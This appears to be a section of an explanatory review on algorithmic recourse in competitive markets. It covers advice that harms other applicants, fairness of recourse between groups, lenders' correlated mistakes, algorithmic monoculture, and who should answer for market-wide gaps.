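Deferred acceptance solves this by sending rejected applicants to their next choice, but recourse takes time. Nobody can spend four months meeting one lender's requirements, be rejected, and then start on the next lender's list. Seekers would have to learn their recourse cost at every provider in advance, and providers would have to commit to places before anyone started making changes. A clearinghouse could then collect both sides' rankings and run the procedure before that work began. The Royal Swedish Academy describes how a clearinghouse improved the American market for new doctors after a series of market failures. A recourse clearinghouse would also need to confirm that people had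 completed the changes and decide what to do with the places of those who hadn't.

Reluctance to switch can also help. Fernandez Abad and colleagues show that if both sides value each match equally, the planner's assignment is stable as long as nobody leaves it for less than double what they have. If people would leave for any gain above 25%, the best possible guarantee is 62.5% of the maximum. Their algorithm achieves this by raising the value of each match in the planner's assignment by 25% and then running deferred acceptance. In the two-seeker example, much less reluctance is enough, because seeker 1 gains only 12.5% by leaving B for A. Anshelevich and colleagues suggest that a matchmaker could propose a good assignment and charge people who leave it.

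In the games with two lenders, applicants got better terms because they could easily take a rival's offer. A fee for switching would protect the planner's assignment but weaken the competition between lenders that produced those terms.

### Advice that harms someone else

A provider or adviser could also take other seekers into account when giving advice. O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, use a prisoner's dilemma to show why this might matter. Two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent, and the table gives the reduction in each one's sentence, in years.

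| | Prisoner 2 betrays | Prisoner 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 betrays** | 3.5, 3.5 | 10, 1 |
| **Prisoner 1 stays silent** | 1, 10 | 5, 5 |

Suppose prisoner 1 stays silent and prisoner 2 betrays. An adviser using standard recourse would recommend that prisoner 1 betray too, which raises prisoner 1's sentence reduction from 1 year to 3.5. It also lowers prisoner 2's reduction from 10 years to 3.5, so the total falls from 11 to 7. If both had been silent, the same advice would have raised the total from 10 to 11 but still harmed prisoner 2.

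O'Brien and Kim propose two alternatives to the standard problem. Both look for the action that costs the advised person least, but with a different condition:

- *Social-welfare-efficient* recourse must increase the sum of everyone's outcomes.
- *Pareto-efficient* recourse must leave nobody worse off.

Economists call a situation "Pareto-efficient" only if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Here the term means only that nobody is harmed, so doing nothing always qualifies. An adviser can also require that the advised person gains.

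They applied these conditions to 3,294 one-round games from a laboratory experiment. Standard advice helped the advised player in 434 games, and in all of them it harmed the opponent and lowered the total payoff. In the other 2,860, the total could rise only if the advised player accepted a loss. These results follow from the experiment's payoffs, under which betrayal always helps the betrayer and lowers the total. The finding that depends on the data is that 87% of the advised players had already chosen betrayal.

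In a recourse market, too, the social-welfare condition can hold when the Pareto condition fails. If A has taken seeker 1 and B has seeker 2, moving to the planner's assignment raises the seekers' total from 1.0 to 1.5 but leaves seeker 1 worse off by 0.1, so it satisfies only the social-welfare condition. Advising seeker 1 to leave the planner's assignment for A satisfies neither condition.

Competition for a single place can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally qualified seekers want a place worth 1, and following the provider's advice reduces a seeker's payoff by 0.3. If neither follows it, each has an even chance of getting the place, so the expected payoff is 0.5. If only one follows it, that seeker gets the place and a payoff of 0.7, while the other gets 0. If both follow it, each again has an even chance, but the expected payoff is only 0.2. Each seeker does better by following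 the advice whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if the provider had given no advice.

Under the Pareto condition, this provider could not advise either of them. A second provider may make harmless advice possible. If it has an empty place that is worth the effort for one of them to reach, advice to go there helps that person and leaves the first place to the other. To give such advice, an adviser would need to know both providers' rules and empty places, and how each seeker's choice affects the others. O'Brien and Kim call the difficulty of learning such causal effects a serious limitation of their approach. A provider that knew all this would still have little reason to send a profitable customer to a rival.

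## Fairness between groups when several providers decide

Most people in a market can have a manageable route to acceptance while one group still bears most of the effort. Research on fair recourse has mainly measured such gaps for one provider at a time.

### Fair recourse at one provider

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, define a group's recourse as the average distance between its rejected members and the decision boundary. They train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping the difference between two groups' averages below a chosen limit. Without such a limit, a lender might tell people in one group to double their net worth and people in another to take a cheap course on managing money. Some object that equal recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, but Gupta and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the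 original standard was right.

A classifier can treat two groups equally in its decisions but unequally in its recourse. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. A bank approves everyone above the average, and these are exactly the people who deserve approval. It accepts half of each group and makes no mistakes, yet rejected people in the more varied group are on average twice as far from approval. Ustun and colleagues compared men and women in German loan data who had the same outcome and similar predicted risk, and found that the difficulty of recourse could differ by gender even though their classifier ignored it.

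Distance is a poor measure of effort when one change causes another. Someone who earns more will probably save more too, and both may count towards a loan. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore use a causal model to calculate how much effort recourse takes. They also propose that recourse is fair to an individual if it would have taken the same effort had that person belonged to another group. The comparison accounts for everything that group membership would have changed, such as education.

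They applied the test to the Adult dataset. One comparison was between two versions of the same young married salesman, one American and one not. The recommendation for the American version was to attend professional school, at a cost of 6.2. For the other version, it was to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 64.2.

A provider can guarantee fairness in this sense by using only features that group membership doesn't influence, provided that both groups can make the same changes at the same cost. But this discards a lot of information. In one simulated dataset, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 65.5%. Gupta and colleagues' method reached only 68.1% on that dataset, although they had reported little loss of accuracy in their own tests.

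Recourse methods can themselves cause discrimination, which is the subject of Perello, Cousins and colleagues' *Discrimination Induced by Algorithmic Recourse Objectives* (2025). For instance, a method that seeks the lowest-cost change may assume that everyone can make the same changes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) drops this assumption on a partly artificial loan dataset. Women already faced higher recourse costs than men, and the difference grew once the method accounted for what each person could change.

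These averages leave out how many people need recourse. Suppose a lender rejects 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another, and the average cost of recourse for those rejected is 2 in both groups. Averaged over everyone in the group, the cost is 0.2 per person in the first and 0.8 in the second. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) propose averaging over the whole group in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. They also use Milli and colleagues' idea of social burden to measure the cost to qualified people whom the classifier wrongly rejects. Their training method tries to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. This is safer than only closing the gap between groups, because a provider could do that by making recourse harder for everyone else.

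### Fair lenders in an unfair market

A provider that passes all these tests may still be part of an unfair market. For example, two lenders might each offer recourse to half of group A and half of group B, choosing independently in group A but choosing the same people in group B.

| Number of offers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 0% |
| Two | 25% | 50% |

Each lender treats the groups identically, but 75% of group A and only 50% of group B get at least one offer. With five lenders, the figures would be 97% for group A and 50% for group B.

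Recourse costs can diverge in the same way. Suppose recourse at each lender costs 1 for half of each group and 3 for the other half, so the average is 2 everywhere. If the two lenders' costs are independent in group A and identical in group B, the lower of a person's two costs averages 1.5 in group A and 2 in group B.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) analyses this problem for ordinary loan offers. In the main model, two lenders decide separately whom to accept, and a borrower needs only one offer. A lender satisfies *equal opportunity* if it accepts the same share of each group's deserving borrowers, meaning those who would repay. The market satisfies *equal opportunity under competition* if the same share of each group's deserving borrowers gets at least one offer.

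Let β be the share of deserving borrowers that each lender wrongly refuses, and ρ the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about deserving borrowers in a group. The share whom both refuse is

β² + ρ·β(1 − β).

If both lenders satisfy equal opportunity, β is the same in both groups, but ρ may not be. The share left without a loan then differs between the groups by β(1 − β) times the difference in ρ. Gradwohl and colleagues describe lenders that have plenty of their own data on one group but buy the same outside model for the other. If β is 10%, independent mistakes leave 1% of the first group without a loan, while shared mistakes leave 10% of the second without one. The gap can reach β if the lenders' mistakes never coincide in one group and always coincide in the other.

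A gap can also arise because fewer lenders serve one group. If everyone in group A can apply to both lenders and everyone in group B can apply to only one, then 1% of group A and 10% of group B again get no loan.

The formula only describes how two yes-or-no decisions overlap, so it also applies to offers of recourse, with β as the share of people who get no offer from a given lender. In the invented example, β is 50% and the gap is 25 percentage points. The result depends on how much a second offer is worth. Both groups receive 100 offers per 100 people, so they would be equally well off on average if a second offer were worth as much as the first. A second offer is a useful fallback, but it seems unlikely to be worth as much as having any route at all.

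### When making each lender fairer backfires

Gradwohl and colleagues also show that correcting each lender separately can widen the gap in the market. The table shows the share of deserving borrowers whom no lender accepts in their two examples. The 2.5% figure is correct if the lenders randomise independently, and the error rate in the second row is 10%.

| | Group A, before and after | Group B, before and after |
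|---|---|---|
| Lenders share a model for group A | 10%, 10% | 10%, 2.5% |
| Second lender serves only group B | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% |

In the first example, each lender wrongly refuses 10% of deserving borrowers in group A and 20% in group B, but the lenders' mistakes overlap less in B. To equalise its own error rates, each lender accepts a random half of the group B applicants it would have refused. The market becomes less equal, but no deserving borrower is worse off, so a regulator might reasonably accept this result.

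The second example is worse. The first lender makes no mistakes about group A and some about group B, but the second lender accepts every deserving applicant in group B anyway. When the first lender equalises its error rates by making mistakes about group A too, people in group A lose loans and no deserving applicant in group B gains one.

To see how often such reversals happen, they trained pairs of classifiers on data from roughly 890,000 LendingClub loans. The data have no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. They applied a standard fairness adjustment to each classifier and repeated each test 500 times. In the three experiments where both lenders served everyone, the adjustment widened the market gap in nearly four fifths of runs with 300 training examples. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 30%, 16% and 17% of runs. In a fourth experiment, where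 one lender served only people with mortgages, the adjustment no longer widened the gap with 100,000 examples.

These percentages show how often the gap widened, not by how much. In the one run the paper reports in detail, the market's gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, while the less fair lender's own gap fell from 3.4 to 1.0. Lenders with a lot of data would usually have made the market fairer, or at least no less fair, by correcting themselves.

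### When every lender uses the same model

The shared outside model in Gradwohl and colleagues' example is a case of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even when conditions stay the same. In their model, two competing firms each choose between their own method of screening applicants and a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the more accurate algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall because they make the same mistakes.

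To illustrate this with loans, suppose each of two lenders has its own test, which wrongly refuses 12% of deserving applicants. If the mistakes are independent, both lenders refuse 1.4%. A shared model that wrongly refuses only 8% is an improvement for each lender, but the share of deserving applicants refused everywhere rises to 8%. (The shared model may still reduce defaults, because people who won't repay also have only one test to get past.)

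According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in practice and documented "outcome homogenization", in which the same people receive the same decision from independently deployed models. Two accurate lenders will refuse many of the same people, so agreement isn't always a fault. It is a problem when both refuse people who would have repaid, and lenders rarely find out who those people are.

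Later work is less pessimistic about the total harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that giving firms the option to share a tool can reduce overall welfare only modestly, because firms that benefit from independent information will seek it out. It also considers a shared score that averages separate estimates, and the chance that firms hire only the best candidates approaches 100% as the number of estimates grows. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

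A large gap between groups is still possible. Total welfare may rise in a market where 95% of people do slightly better and the same 5% can't get a loan anywhere. Lenders that share an averaged score make fewer mistakes, but anyone the score underrates has no other lender to try.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* examines whether such agreement lasts, using a simulated freight market in which AI models choose carriers. At first the models' choices agreed as strongly as earlier theory would predict. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices. For example, a popular carrier can run out of trucks, and shippers then use others. Rejected borrowers aren't automatically helped in this way, although a lender could profit from lending to the creditworthy ones if it found a way to identify them.

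### One change for everyone, or a different one for each

One advantage of shared rules is that a person seeking recourse can satisfy every lender with a single change. How much this helps depends on whether the lenders also change their rules together.

In another invented example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each change a lender asks for costs the applicant 0.4. Each lender's advice has a 70% chance of still being valid when the applicant finishes making the changes.

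| What the lenders ask for | Chance of a loan | Applicant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same change, rules updated separately | 91% | 0.51 |
| Same change, one shared rule | 70% | 0.30 |
| Different changes, tried one after the other | 91% | 0.39 |
| Different changes, time for only one | 70% | 0.30 |

Applicants do best when lenders set the same requirement but otherwise act independently. If both lenders use the same model, one update cancels both offers, so the second lender doesn't help the applicant. Different requirements are better than a shared model, as long as the applicant has time to try again and the required changes don't conflict, as they do when some committees tell an academic to publish more and others say to publish less.

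Different requirements also help people who can't make a particular change. Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B can't make a given change, and whether someone can make one change is independent of whether they can make another. If both lenders ask for the same change, 30% of A and 50% of B have no recourse. If they ask for different ones, the figures fall to 9% and 25%. The gap narrows from 20 to 16 percentage points, but someone in B goes from being 1.7 times as likely as someone in A to have no recourse to 2.8 times as likely.

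A lender that profits when applicants improve has its own reason to avoid sharing a requirement with rivals, who could then poach people who complete its programme. It would prefer a requirement that only it rewards, such as a record of savings in one of its own accounts.

### Who should answer for the gap

In the first invented example, 50% of group B get no offer from either lender, compared with 25% of group A, even though neither lender has treated the groups differently. There are three main views about who should address this gap.

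One view is that each firm should keep its own recourse fair, since it knows its own classifier and can often make changes that applicants can't. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies advice designed to stay valid when a model is updated. Such advice requires more of applicants and can widen the gaps between groups. The paper suggests that developers take on some of the burden by choosing, at each update, a model that keeps more of the old advice valid.

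Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, describe a possible division of labour between an outside body and the provider. The outside body decides which changes are desirable and how to measure differences between groups in the incentive to make them. The provider decides how large a difference to tolerate, then finds its best rule within that limit. In their experiments, limiting the difference worsened the provider's results most where the groups already differed in the features that the outside body wanted people to improve. A provider that chose its own limit would probably allow the largest differences in those cases, so a regulator would have to set the limit itself.

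The strongest objection to imposing duties on each firm is that both lenders in the example already comply, so neither has anything to correct. Gradwohl and colleagues' second example also shows that a correction can take loans away from one group without helping the other.

Another view is that the duty should apply to the market as a whole. A regulator would measure what share of each group has at least one feasible route to acceptance and act if the shares were too far apart. Khotanlou and colleagues support this view by pointing out that advice to individuals also allocates places across a system. Their planner could favour people with poor outcomes, but real markets have no planner. To close the gap in the example, one lender would have to offer recourse to people in group B whom it considers less promising than those it chose.

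It isn't clear which lender that should be, and this is the most serious difficulty with a market-wide duty. Suppose both lenders chose independently in group B, and then the second switched to the first one's model. The share of the group with an offer would fall from 75% to 50%, and the first lender would be part of an unfair market even though it had changed nothing. If the regulator told the two lenders to resolve this themselves, they would have to discuss which applicants each would take, and they would need the same discussion to stop competing.

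A third possibility is to support the applicants. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that some unfairness in recourse comes from conditions in society, and that subsidies or tax breaks for particular groups may address it better than changes to a classifier. Applicants can use a subsidy at any lender, and nobody has to decide which lender is responsible. But a subsidy does nothing for the half of group B who have no offer to act on, unless it leads a lender to make them one. As in the single-provider case, lenders may also respond to subsidies by changing their terms. Where places are limited, as in Jabbari's model, widespread support mostly raises the threshold. Barrainkua and colleagues also raise a moral objection, that people whom a classifier wrongly rejects have to work to correct someone else's mistake. A subsidy reduces their expense but leaves them responsible for the correction.

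The case for a duty is clearest when the gap comes from a shared model, because the company that sells the model knows how many lenders use it and could test how many qualified people in each group it would exclude from all of them. Each lender could then remain responsible for its own recourse costs. This approach would still miss gaps that arise because fewer lenders serve one group, or because lenders reach the same decisions without sharing anything, which Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest may happen naturally as lenders' data improve.
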